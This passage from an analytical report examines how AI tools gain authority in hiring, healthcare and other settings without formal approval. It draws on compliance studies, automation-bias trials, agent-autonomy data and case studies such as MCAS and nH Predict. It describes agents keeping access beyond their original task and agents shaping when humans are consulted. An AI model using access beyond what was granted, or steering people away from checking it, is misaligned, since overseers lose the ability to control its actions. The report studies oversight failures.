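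Suppose a hiring manager officially gives an AI ranking a weight of 30%, experience 30% and an interview 40%, which puts the ranking below the threshold for oversight. If the manager reads the ranking before each interview and starts to score highly ranked candidates more generously, it also affects the interview score. The ranking may then matter more than any other factor, even though the official weights haven't changed.

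*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the institute Data & Society, looked at the law about five months after it took effect. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

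The researchers argue that nobody can tell whether those figures show mass disobedience. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might be waiting for an auditor, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Two employers using the same tool could even have different legal duties, depending on how much weight each gives it.

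Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letter, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers couldn't check these answers, and the firms that replied may not be typical. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the tool wasn't covered. Some employers assured applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone doesn't put a tool outside the law, which can also cover a tool whose output counts for more than any other criterion.

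A later audit by DiNapoli's office examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

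The comparison is damaging, but it covers only some of the ways enforcement could fail. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, other researchers had already identified the 32 companies as having published bias audits. The comparison therefore measures how well the department read audits that employers had chosen to post, and can't show how many other employers had wrongly decided that the law didn't cover them. However, the auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other users of such tools.

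The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. In one case, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but with a complaint line this unreliable, it would have seen little evidence even if violations were widespread. It accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

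*Null Compliance* reported that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors concluded that it had the power and rarely used it. That disagreement may matter less now. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department, with more money, staff and data expertise, under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department asks. The 2024 results therefore describe the law's first months, and compliance may be quite different today.

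### What calling a tool "advisory" does

Calling a tool "advisory" on an entry form is partly a prediction about how people will use it. The label would have been fair while the hiring manager in the earlier example studied half of the files. Once the manager studied only one in twenty, the tool's output determined most cases, but nothing had happened that would normally prompt anyone to fill in a new form.

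The label also affects what evidence the organisation collects. If a federal agency finds that a use isn't high-impact, it no longer has to follow the minimum practices, which include testing, an impact assessment and monitoring after launch. Those practices are the most likely to reveal that staff have stopped checking the output. An outdated label can therefore last longer, because the checks that might have corrected it are no longer required.

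A wrong claim that an AI use falls outside the rules does less damage if the organisation has to put it in writing. A federal agency that finds a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact must generally publish a summary of the finding and its justification, so an auditor can later compare the stated workflow with the real one. Kupor's guidance also keeps some duties in place for hiring tools that aren't classed as high-impact, including periodic checks that AI-assisted rankings apply veterans' preference correctly. In New York City, an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool doesn't have to publish anything, so an investigator has no statement to test and may not know that the tool exists.

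There are good reasons to let organisations classify their own uses. They know their workflows better than a regulator does, and no outside body could examine every chatbot and spreadsheet plug-in. A test based on how much an organisation relies on a tool can also encourage better behaviour. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that employers might rely less on a tool to avoid being covered by the law, and one employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

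The study nevertheless recommends covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking from applicants' data, whatever the employer says about its use. This would make the law harder to avoid and easier to enforce. But it would also impose audits on employers whose managers ignore the ranking, and remove an incentive to rely on it less. The broader rule would help a committee worried about gradual change, because the tool would already be under review when managers began to defer to it.

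### From the manager's desk to the boardroom

Overseers know a system exists once it is on the inventory, but they learn more about it through a series of reports, each shorter than the last. Suppose a hiring manager has 200 applicants and a list of the tool's top ten. She opens twelve files and has doubts about two of the ten, but she has no time to look for replacements, so she approves the list.

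Suppose a manager approves a shortlist in hiring software. The software records her approval and the time, but it probably doesn't record her doubts, and it may not record which files she opened. Her department's monthly report combines that approval with 59 others. It shows that 60 posts were filled in an average of 31 days and that a manager approved every shortlist, but not which managers were careful and which were hurried. The management AI committee gets a quarterly summary covering several tools, with an accuracy figure, a count of incidents and a note that human review is in place, but not how long the reviews took.

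The board committee then gets a page on the whole AI programme, where it might read that 14 of 15 high-risk systems have passed validation. The hiring tool is now one of the 14 and may not appear by name. The full board hears a few minutes from the committee's chair. Everyone in this invented example has reported accurately, and directors couldn't review the raw records of every decision anyway. But the first step left out the most important fact, that the manager approved a list she hadn't really examined.

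Directors can ask for different information, but in 2025 few boards had specified what they wanted. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) *Data Pack* (2025) reports a survey of 146 people who serve or support the boards of US public companies. Respondents could select any number of activities that their board had performed.

| Activity | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for a full-board discussion of AI | 62% | 91 |
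| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 53 |
| Added AI oversight to committee charters | 27% | 40 |
| Conducted an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% | 33 |
| Set metrics for management's reports | 6% | 9 |

About ten times as many respondents said that their board had discussed AI as said that it had set metrics for the reports. The last two rows may make boards look less informed than they were, since management could have compiled an inventory or chosen good metrics without the board's involvement. But then management, whose work the board oversees, would also have decided what the board saw. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2025) concludes that boards' focus improved during the year while their governance practices lagged.

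Boards may have caught up somewhat since then. NACD (2026) surveyed 192 people for the 2026 edition, and its public summaries suggest that the information problem persists, though they don't update the figures in the table. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) reports gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need, but this finding concerns risk in general, not AI specifically. NACD also found that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and other new technologies, and the resulting workforce changes, would affect the company's talent strategy.

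### What the usual figures measure

Companies seldom publish their board papers, so the best public guide to their contents is what advisers recommend. PwC's sample measures include return on investment, the share of uses with a risk level, the share of high-risk systems that pass validation, and the number of serious incidents that reach senior leaders. Protiviti's *AI Oversight*, from another consulting firm that sells help with AI, suggests tracking returns, the share of uses running at scale, and the share of major AI projects that have had a documented risk review. These measures are reasonable for directors to track, but they show very little about who makes the decisions.

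| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out about who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Which systems the organisation has registered, and for what purpose | Whether staff still use each system in the way the entry describes |
| Accuracy | How often the output matches a chosen standard | Whether anyone would notice and correct a wrong output |
| Incident count | Problems that someone recognised and reported | Errors that nobody saw, such as a good applicant whom no one interviewed |
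| Return on investment | Money or time gained against cost | Whether the time saved came from routine work or from checking |
| Completed project reviews | The share of AI projects that went through governance review | Everything that changed after the review |
| Completed human reviews | The share of outputs that a person signed off | Whether the person examined the case and could have reached another result |

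Some of these figures can improve because people have stopped checking. Return on investment is the simplest example. If managers used to spend six minutes on each of 200 files and now spend one, the company saves nearly 17 hours per vacancy. A report to the board would show those hours as a productivity gain, which they may be, but the managers could also have saved the time by no longer reading the files.

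Accuracy can mislead in the same direction when the standard is the manager's own decision. Suppose the tool and an attentive manager would agree on 70% of applicants, and an inattentive manager always accepts the tool's recommendation. If E is again the share of files that the manager studies, the measured agreement is

0.7 × E + 1 × (1 − E)

Agreement is 85% when E is 0.5 and 98.5% when E is 0.05. The tool hasn't changed, but on a chart it would seem to have become much more accurate. A comparison with later job performance would avoid this error, but it takes longer and usually covers only the people the company hired.

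A low incident count can mean that little went wrong or that reports didn't arrive, the same weakness that the 311 test calls exposed in New York. With a hiring tool, people may not see anything to report, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and the manager never meets the applicants the ranking left out.

PwC's guide says that management should determine when a human must approve, review or override an output, and that boards should get additional reporting on systems that make significant judgements or decisions. But none of its sample measures would show how often people change an output or how closely they examine it. One measure tracks the share of employees who trust the company's adoption of AI. Employees who trust a tool more may also check it less, but directors would naturally read a rise in this measure as good news.

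Most directors don't rate the information they get about AI highly. In PwC's 2026 survey, 31% rated information on workforce readiness as good or excellent, 25% said the same of information on AI investments and returns, and 18% said so of metrics that link AI's outcomes and risks to business performance.

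## How does an AI system gain authority that nobody approved?

The manager who approved a shortlist she hadn't examined was short of time and didn't intend to hand her job to the ranking tool. A de facto transfer can build up from many steps like hers, each so ordinary that nobody would think of taking it to a committee. Some steps change how people use a system, while others change the system, its settings or its purpose as people carry on as before. Researchers have run good experiments on whether people accept wrong advice from AI, but the evidence for several of the other routes is little more than plausible examples.

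### People stop expecting mistakes

The best-studied route starts with a tool that is usually right. At first, the manager reads the files behind each ranking and finds few errors. She checks less often because checking seems to gain her little, and when a bad ranking arrives, she approves it too. She may never learn that it was bad, so nothing prompts her to start checking again. Researchers use the term automation bias for excessive deference to automated output. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a closely related problem called automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones.

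The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

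The product was simulated, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases. Every reader saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of their deference came from seeing those, and they might have been just as easy to mislead on the first case.

Some training in how AI fails doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the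 AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the altered cases was about 28 points. That gap probably overstates the harm caused by deferring to the AI. Physicians who received bad advice on those cases also missed out on good advice, and some might have got the diagnosis wrong on their own, which the trial couldn't measure because it had no group without AI. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

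### Trust that a tool has earned

A manager uses a ranking sensibly if she follows it because she has tested it and found it good. To distinguish this trust from deference, researchers need to know what she would have decided alone and whether the ranking was right.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected both facts. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. This gave two rates:

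- When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time.
- When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the original answer 64.6% of the time.

Ideal use of the AI would put the switching and keeping rates both at 100%, while blind deference would put the switching rate near 100% and the keeping rate near zero. These physicians were therefore using some judgement, and the AI raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

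The physicians' judgement depended heavily on the citations. When the AI was wrong but at least one of its sources seemed to support it, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When no source seemed to support the AI, they kept it in 23 of 25. These samples are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so someone already leaning towards the AI's answer may have rated them generously. Relying on the citations was reasonable, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others. But it misled physicians when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

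Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial that compared their diagnoses with and without AI, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. Complacency should be worst with a model that is right nearly 98% of the time, so this result counts against the idea that reliable AI inevitably makes people stop checking. It isn't decisive, because the pathologists may have got some of those 120 wrong without AI too, and people in a trial know that someone will assess their work.

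### Less time for each case

Authority can also shift to an AI tool without anyone changing their opinion of it. The tool reduces the work needed for each case, so the organisation takes on more cases or assigns fewer people. Reviewers can still reject an output, but they no longer have time to check whether they should.

A manager who has five hours to read applications, and needs six minutes to read each one properly, can read 50. If she receives 50, she can read them all, and the AI tool need not decide any. If the department is pleased with the tool and advertises more widely, she might receive 200 and can read at most a quarter of them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that caps E, the share of cases the principal (here, the manager) understands, at 0.25. If the tool finds a good candidate 90% of the time, its choice decides at least (1 − 0.25) × 0.9, or 67.5%, of cases.

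According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI output the harder it is to check independently. LSI gives the example of a procurement team that accepts automated risk scores for suppliers and then finds that it rarely grants exceptions, because the human route is slow. Like LSI's recruitment example, this is an illustration, not a reported case.

It is still unclear how much work one person can supervise. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers a manager can effectively manage. They say it is crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The number will vary with the task, and an organisation that hasn't measured it is guessing how much work each supervisor can handle.

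### Options that people never see

A careful reviewer with plenty of time can still lose authority if the system chooses what she reviews. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 200 applicants and shows a manager the top ten. She reads all ten files, ignores the order and picks the person ranked ninth. She used her own judgement to choose among the ten, but the tool had already ruled out the other 190. That would still be true if she rejected the tool's first choice every time. This is one reason the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that people change or reject, can mislead.

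The framework for science teams made this point about anyone who controls the evidence and alternatives, and Park applies it to AI systems that propose the options. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) extends the argument to the records used to check decisions. Software that retrieves and ranks documents acts as a gatekeeper for what a user treats as the evidence, so someone who later checks a decision may be relying on material the same system selected. The paper draws on administrative history, in which intermediaries could shape outcomes without any formal constitutional change. The problem is therefore older than AI, but software can now select and rank material from every file in a department.

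These arguments are mostly theoretical, but the dermatology study contains a small example. The physicians judged the AI's answer by sources the AI had retrieved. In 15 of the 23 cases where those sources seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer. A physician who had searched the literature independently might have found something different.

### Thresholds and default settings

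Whoever sets a threshold decides some of the cases, as the analyst did by raising the hiring tool's cut-off score. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), adds that data can't determine the right threshold. With software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, a lower threshold flags more people who would not have reoffended, while a higher one misses more who would have.

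Such a choice can look like maintenance. A hiring system might send a case to a person whenever its confidence is below 80%. The reviewers fall behind, a manager complains about the backlog, and an administrator lowers the threshold to 60%, which clears the backlog. Every case between 60% and 80% now goes through without human review, although everyone involved would say they had fixed a delay.

The best data on how people change a setting like this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

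A programmer who lets Claude Code act without confirming each action has usually delegated her own work, as she is entitled to. The change matters more to her employer. The company might have approved Claude Code on the understanding that staff would confirm each action. A year later, staff could have stopped doing so in a large share of sessions without anyone telling the committee.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic explains the difference as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when it matters. This is plausible, and it would be better supervision than step-by-step approval if users barely read the prompts. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users approve 93% of individual prompts,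 which could reflect careful reading or habitual clicking. An interruption usually takes more thought. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

There are other ways to read the same figures. The news site The Decoder stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they do let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. Some of the rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% could also come from a different mix of users, with more enthusiasts who were always inclined to trust the agent. The data on automatic approval covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

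Counting interruptions also doesn't reveal which errors users missed. Some of Anthropic's internal data comes closer to measuring whether trust was earned. Between August and December 2025, its staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Justified delegation should produce this pattern, although Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded.

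People supervised complex work less closely. When outside customers' agents acted through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The difference is partly the workload problem again, since approving each step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Those questions are useful, but they also mean that the agent often determines when a person is consulted.

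Nearly half of the agent activity in the interface data was software engineering, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the pattern may differ in law, medicine or finance, where checking an output can take as much expertise as producing it. Agents have also improved a lot since early 2026, so users may well delegate more now.

### Permissions that outlast their task

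An agent that schedules interviews needs access to a calendar and an email account. When the scheduling is done, nobody has a reason to remove the access. A few months later, a colleague asks the agent to answer candidates' questions, which it can do with the access it already has. Then someone asks it to tell unsuccessful candidates the result. The agent now sends rejections using access that IT staff granted for scheduling interviews, and each person who gave it a new task could reasonably assume that somebody had approved the access.

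The collection of agent failures mentioned earlier includes cases of this kind. Anthropic's figures on agents in general are somewhat reassuring. In its study, 80% of agent actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But Anthropic examined these actions one at a time, so a restriction written for last year's task would count as a safeguard even if it no longer suited the current one.

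Permissions become harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone covers nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. If a scheduling agent passes a message to a second agent, which passes it to a third, a small misunderstanding of what the original user wanted can pass through all three without any of them questioning it. They suggest stricter controls on irreversible actions, so that sending an email would need more authority than drafting one.

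### New purposes and new versions

A tool can gain influence when people find a second use for it. A ranking that managers used to choose whom to interview might seem a convenient way to set starting salaries, since the scores are already in the system. Pilot projects can also gain influence. LSI describes experiments that become part of daily operations while the organisation still treats them as trials, with informal checks and thin documentation.

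The CAN score, used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), shows how an extra use can spread a tool's errors. The score helps identify veterans at high risk of hospitalisation or death, but it is also tied to national quality measures, such as how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care visits. In an interview with the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network, the physician Ravi Parikh said that the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalised or died had declined by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives by 2021. Those errors could affect both which patients get attention and how well a hospital appears to perform. The VA may have approved both uses, so this isn't necessarily a de facto transfer of authority. But a committee that had reviewed the score only as a prompt for doctors would not have considered its effect on hospitals'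 measured performance.

In the VA's case, the score became less accurate during ordinary use. With commercial models, the vendor can change the behaviour directly. LSI points out that two practically identical cases can get different outputs because of a model update. The manager may have spent a year checking the old version and had good reason to trust it, but after an update she is extending that trust to software she has never tested.

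A change can also be hard to notice in ordinary use. Park calculates how far an organisation would have to push a model from its normal behaviour before it reversed its preferred recommendation. If the model picks an option with probability p under neutral conditions, the minimum push is

½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

The result is about 0.51 when p is 0.90 and about 1.61 when p is 0.99. An update that moved the model from 90% to 99% would change its answer in only about one neutral case in eleven, which few users would notice. But a company that needed the opposite answer for a good reason would have to push the model about three times as far to get it. This update is hypothetical, and how often real updates shift authority in this way is unknown.

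### Losing the skill to decide

People who rarely decide without a tool may get worse at deciding on their own, and new staff may never learn how. A manager who has followed a tool's rankings of job candidates for five years can still open a file, but she may no longer have a clear idea of what makes a good candidate. More time or a reminder to think independently wouldn't help her much. Switching the tool off would also become disruptive, so the organisation would have a strong reason to keep it even if it did badly in a review.

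Wang and Baiocchi (2026) define this loss in measurable terms in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Their "skilling effect" is the difference in outcomes between people who have just lost a tool they used until today and people who never had it. Their "habituation effect" is the difference in outcomes between people who have had the tool all along and people who first get it today. The total effect of giving people the tool is the immediate benefit of a first use plus the habituation effect.

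That sum can hide a decline in how well people use the tool. If a tool improves decisions by 10 points on first use and habituation later takes away 6, a trial that compares users with non-users at the end will show a gain of 4 points. To separate the two effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose trials in which some participants always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with how behaviour changes under repeated exposure.

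### Judges who went back to their old habits

The longest field studies come from criminal courts, where risk scores lost influence over time. A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson's study of more than one million criminal cases, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail, but that the changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

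In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that risk scores in Virginia led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that judges often override these tools, which have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, criticises other researchers for assuming without evidence that judges, police officers and government workers rely uncritically on such software.

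These cases are a real problem for any claim that authority shifts steadily towards machines, but they may not carry over to newer systems. Most of the courtroom tools use older statistical formulas, and reviews of pretrial instruments give them scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges are also used to making the final decision. A hiring manager with a quicker, more persuasive tool and a boss who wants the post filled is in a weaker position to overrule the tool.

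Judges who kept control didn't clearly make better decisions either. In Kentucky, the extra releases led to more missed court dates and more pretrial crime, so judges may have had reasons to cut back on them. In Virginia, the scores did not robustly reduce reoffending, at least partly because of judges' discretion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there is little evidence on when an override improves a decision.

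People can reject good advice for poor reasons. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on how concern for one's image affects the use of AI. Participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. The treatment group followed them 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group, and its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with about 80.9% for the control group. The answers its members substituted for the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time.

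A better aim is to help people reject the outputs that are wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were an average from three other language models, so the physicians became somewhat less dependent on ChatGPT by relying on more AI and on whoever set the thresholds for the colours.

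### The missing long-run study

To find out whether professionals gradually surrender decisions to a modern AI system, researchers would need to combine features that existing studies have separately.

| Study | Records what people decide without the AI | Knows when the AI was wrong | Follows use over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes, before each piece of advice | Yes | No, 16 questions each |
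| Dratsch and colleagues | No | Yes | No, 50 mammograms each |
| The trial in Pakistan | No | Yes, in the altered cases | No, 75 minutes |
| Anthropic | No | No | Yes, for months |
| Stevenson's Kentucky study | Only decisions from before the law | Partly, from the conduct of released defendants | Yes, for years |

The experiments can identify deference but end too soon to show whether it grows. The field data covers long enough periods, but researchers can't use it to distinguish a judge or programmer who has learned when to trust a system from one who no longer thinks about whether to trust it. No good study seems to have tracked the same professionals' override rates over several years of work with a modern AI system while also testing whether their overrides were right.

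Even Wang and Baiocchi's design assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial. A company that buys a commercial model may get several new versions in that time, and its staff will adapt to each one.

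## What did the overseers know in documented cases?

Official inquiries and lawsuits can sometimes show what a committee or regulator heard about a system while it was in use, because investigators and judges can make an organisation hand over minutes, emails and test results. Experiments can show whether people defer to a system, but not what its overseers heard. Four cases have left a useful record: flight software at Boeing, a tool that predicts how long patients will need care, an Australian debt-recovery scheme and a sepsis alert at an American hospital. Only some of them involve anything like a de facto transfer of authority.

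### Boeing's MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is flight software on Boeing's 737 MAX that follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. When the nose points too steeply into the airflow, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The version Boeing described in its safety documents for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees.

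In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, partly because a control surface has less effect at low speed and must move further to do the same work. Boeing also made the system easier to set off by mistake. The early version activated only with both a steep angle and a high g-force, while the new one could act on the angle alone, as measured by a single sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

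According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's chief engineer on the project approved this change but told investigators that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA group that sets training requirements agreed. The FAA certified the first MAX model on 8 March 2017, according to the committee's preliminary findings, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

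The Transportation Department's inspector general also examined who at the FAA had known, and found that this varied by office.

| Who | What they knew before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the wider role, but said he didn't know about the single sensor |
| Boeing's chief technical pilot | Learned of the wider role by November 2016, after asking the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual |
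| FAA flight-test staff | Knew of the wider role |
| Key FAA certification engineers | Told the inspector general that they didn't know |
| FAA training group | Agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual without knowing of the wider role |
| Airline pilots | Mostly didn't know that MCAS existed |

Only some of the FAA's staff, therefore, knew about the final configuration. Boeing said in 2019 that the FAA had considered that configuration before certifying the aircraft, which fits what the flight-test staff knew. But the people who set pilot training were working from the older description, and nobody was required to send the change back to them before they signed.

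Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the committee's finding that Boeing employees carried out some certification tasks for the FAA, which left them with conflicting loyalties. The committee's report, written by its Democratic majority staff, accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA training group. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

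Most pilots learned of MCAS only after a Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. The gap between 0.6 and 2.5 degrees became widely known in March 2019, when the Seattle Times reported it a week after a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed another 157. Separate court rulings in Delaware addressed what Boeing's directors heard and whether they should have asked for more.

The change to MCAS gave the software more authority over the aircraft and the pilots less, and someone at Boeing with the right to approve it did so. The failure was that earlier approvals were out of date. The FAA training group had agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual based on a version of the system that Boeing was no longer building.

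### UnitedHealth and naviHealth

The UnitedHealth case is closer to the ranking tool for job applicants, because the software makes a prediction and a person is supposed to decide. It concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must agree to pay for care before the patient gets it. This includes stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after hospital. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) reports that such a stay cost about $14,650 on average in 2022, while 30 days of care at home cost about $1,907.

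naviHealth manages this care for several insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare, the largest of them, in July 2019, and a subsidiary of UnitedHealthcare's parent company bought it in May 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the patient will stay in the facility, how much they will recover and where they will go next.

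UnitedHealth Group gives its account of nH Predict in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the tool. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physiotherapists and similar professionals) can approve care, but only about 122 physicians, called medical directors, can deny it. The company says the medical directors judge each case individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict.

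Even on this account, the prediction does more than help a family plan, because care coordinators use it when they set the date for checking whether a patient still needs the facility. The coordinator then either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician who can end it. Coordinators can choose another date, and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. But if coordinators usually accept the suggested date, the algorithm influences when each patient's coverage first comes into question.

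#### What the committee heard

The public record contains little about who approved nH Predict or on what terms. The Senate investigators did obtain minutes about two other tools from UnitedHealthcare's Utilization Management Program Committee, a management committee that decides which services need prior authorisation. The minutes are a rare record of what such a committee heard before it voted.

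In April 2021, the committee considered Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which points a reviewer to the relevant evidence in a patient's file. According to the minutes, the tool is never a valid reason to approve or deny a case. Members asked whether it might introduce bias, and heard that the doctor or nurse on the case was responsible for checking the evidence. They also heard that it shortened each review by six to ten minutes, and the committee approved it. As with the hours that hiring managers saved, reviewers could have saved this time by searching less or by checking less, and the committee was relying on the checking to guard against bias.

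The other tool, an "auto authorization model", sorted requests by whether the system could approve them automatically or they needed human review. At the same April meeting, the committee learned that early tests had led to faster handling and more denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials resulted from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. In May, members worried about the cost of rising manual review. They tentatively approved the model and agreed to revisit whether some requests should move from automatic decision to human review.

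This committee knew before the model went into wide use that it was likely to change outcomes. The committee planned to look again, but the investigators' account doesn't make clear whether it did. The explanation it received may have been right, since a tool that finds overlooked evidence should change some decisions. The minutes indicate that clinicians who used the model denied more often. As the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations acknowledges in a footnote, the minutes don't indicate that the model took denials away from clinicians. They also don't show whether clinicians were following the tool, which would still be a shift in real authority, or weighing what it found, which would be better judgement.

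#### How the denial rates changed

The investigators also obtained denial rates that insurers don't have to report.

| UnitedHealthcare's initial denials of prior authorisation | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in facilities after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities alone | 1.4% | 12.6% |

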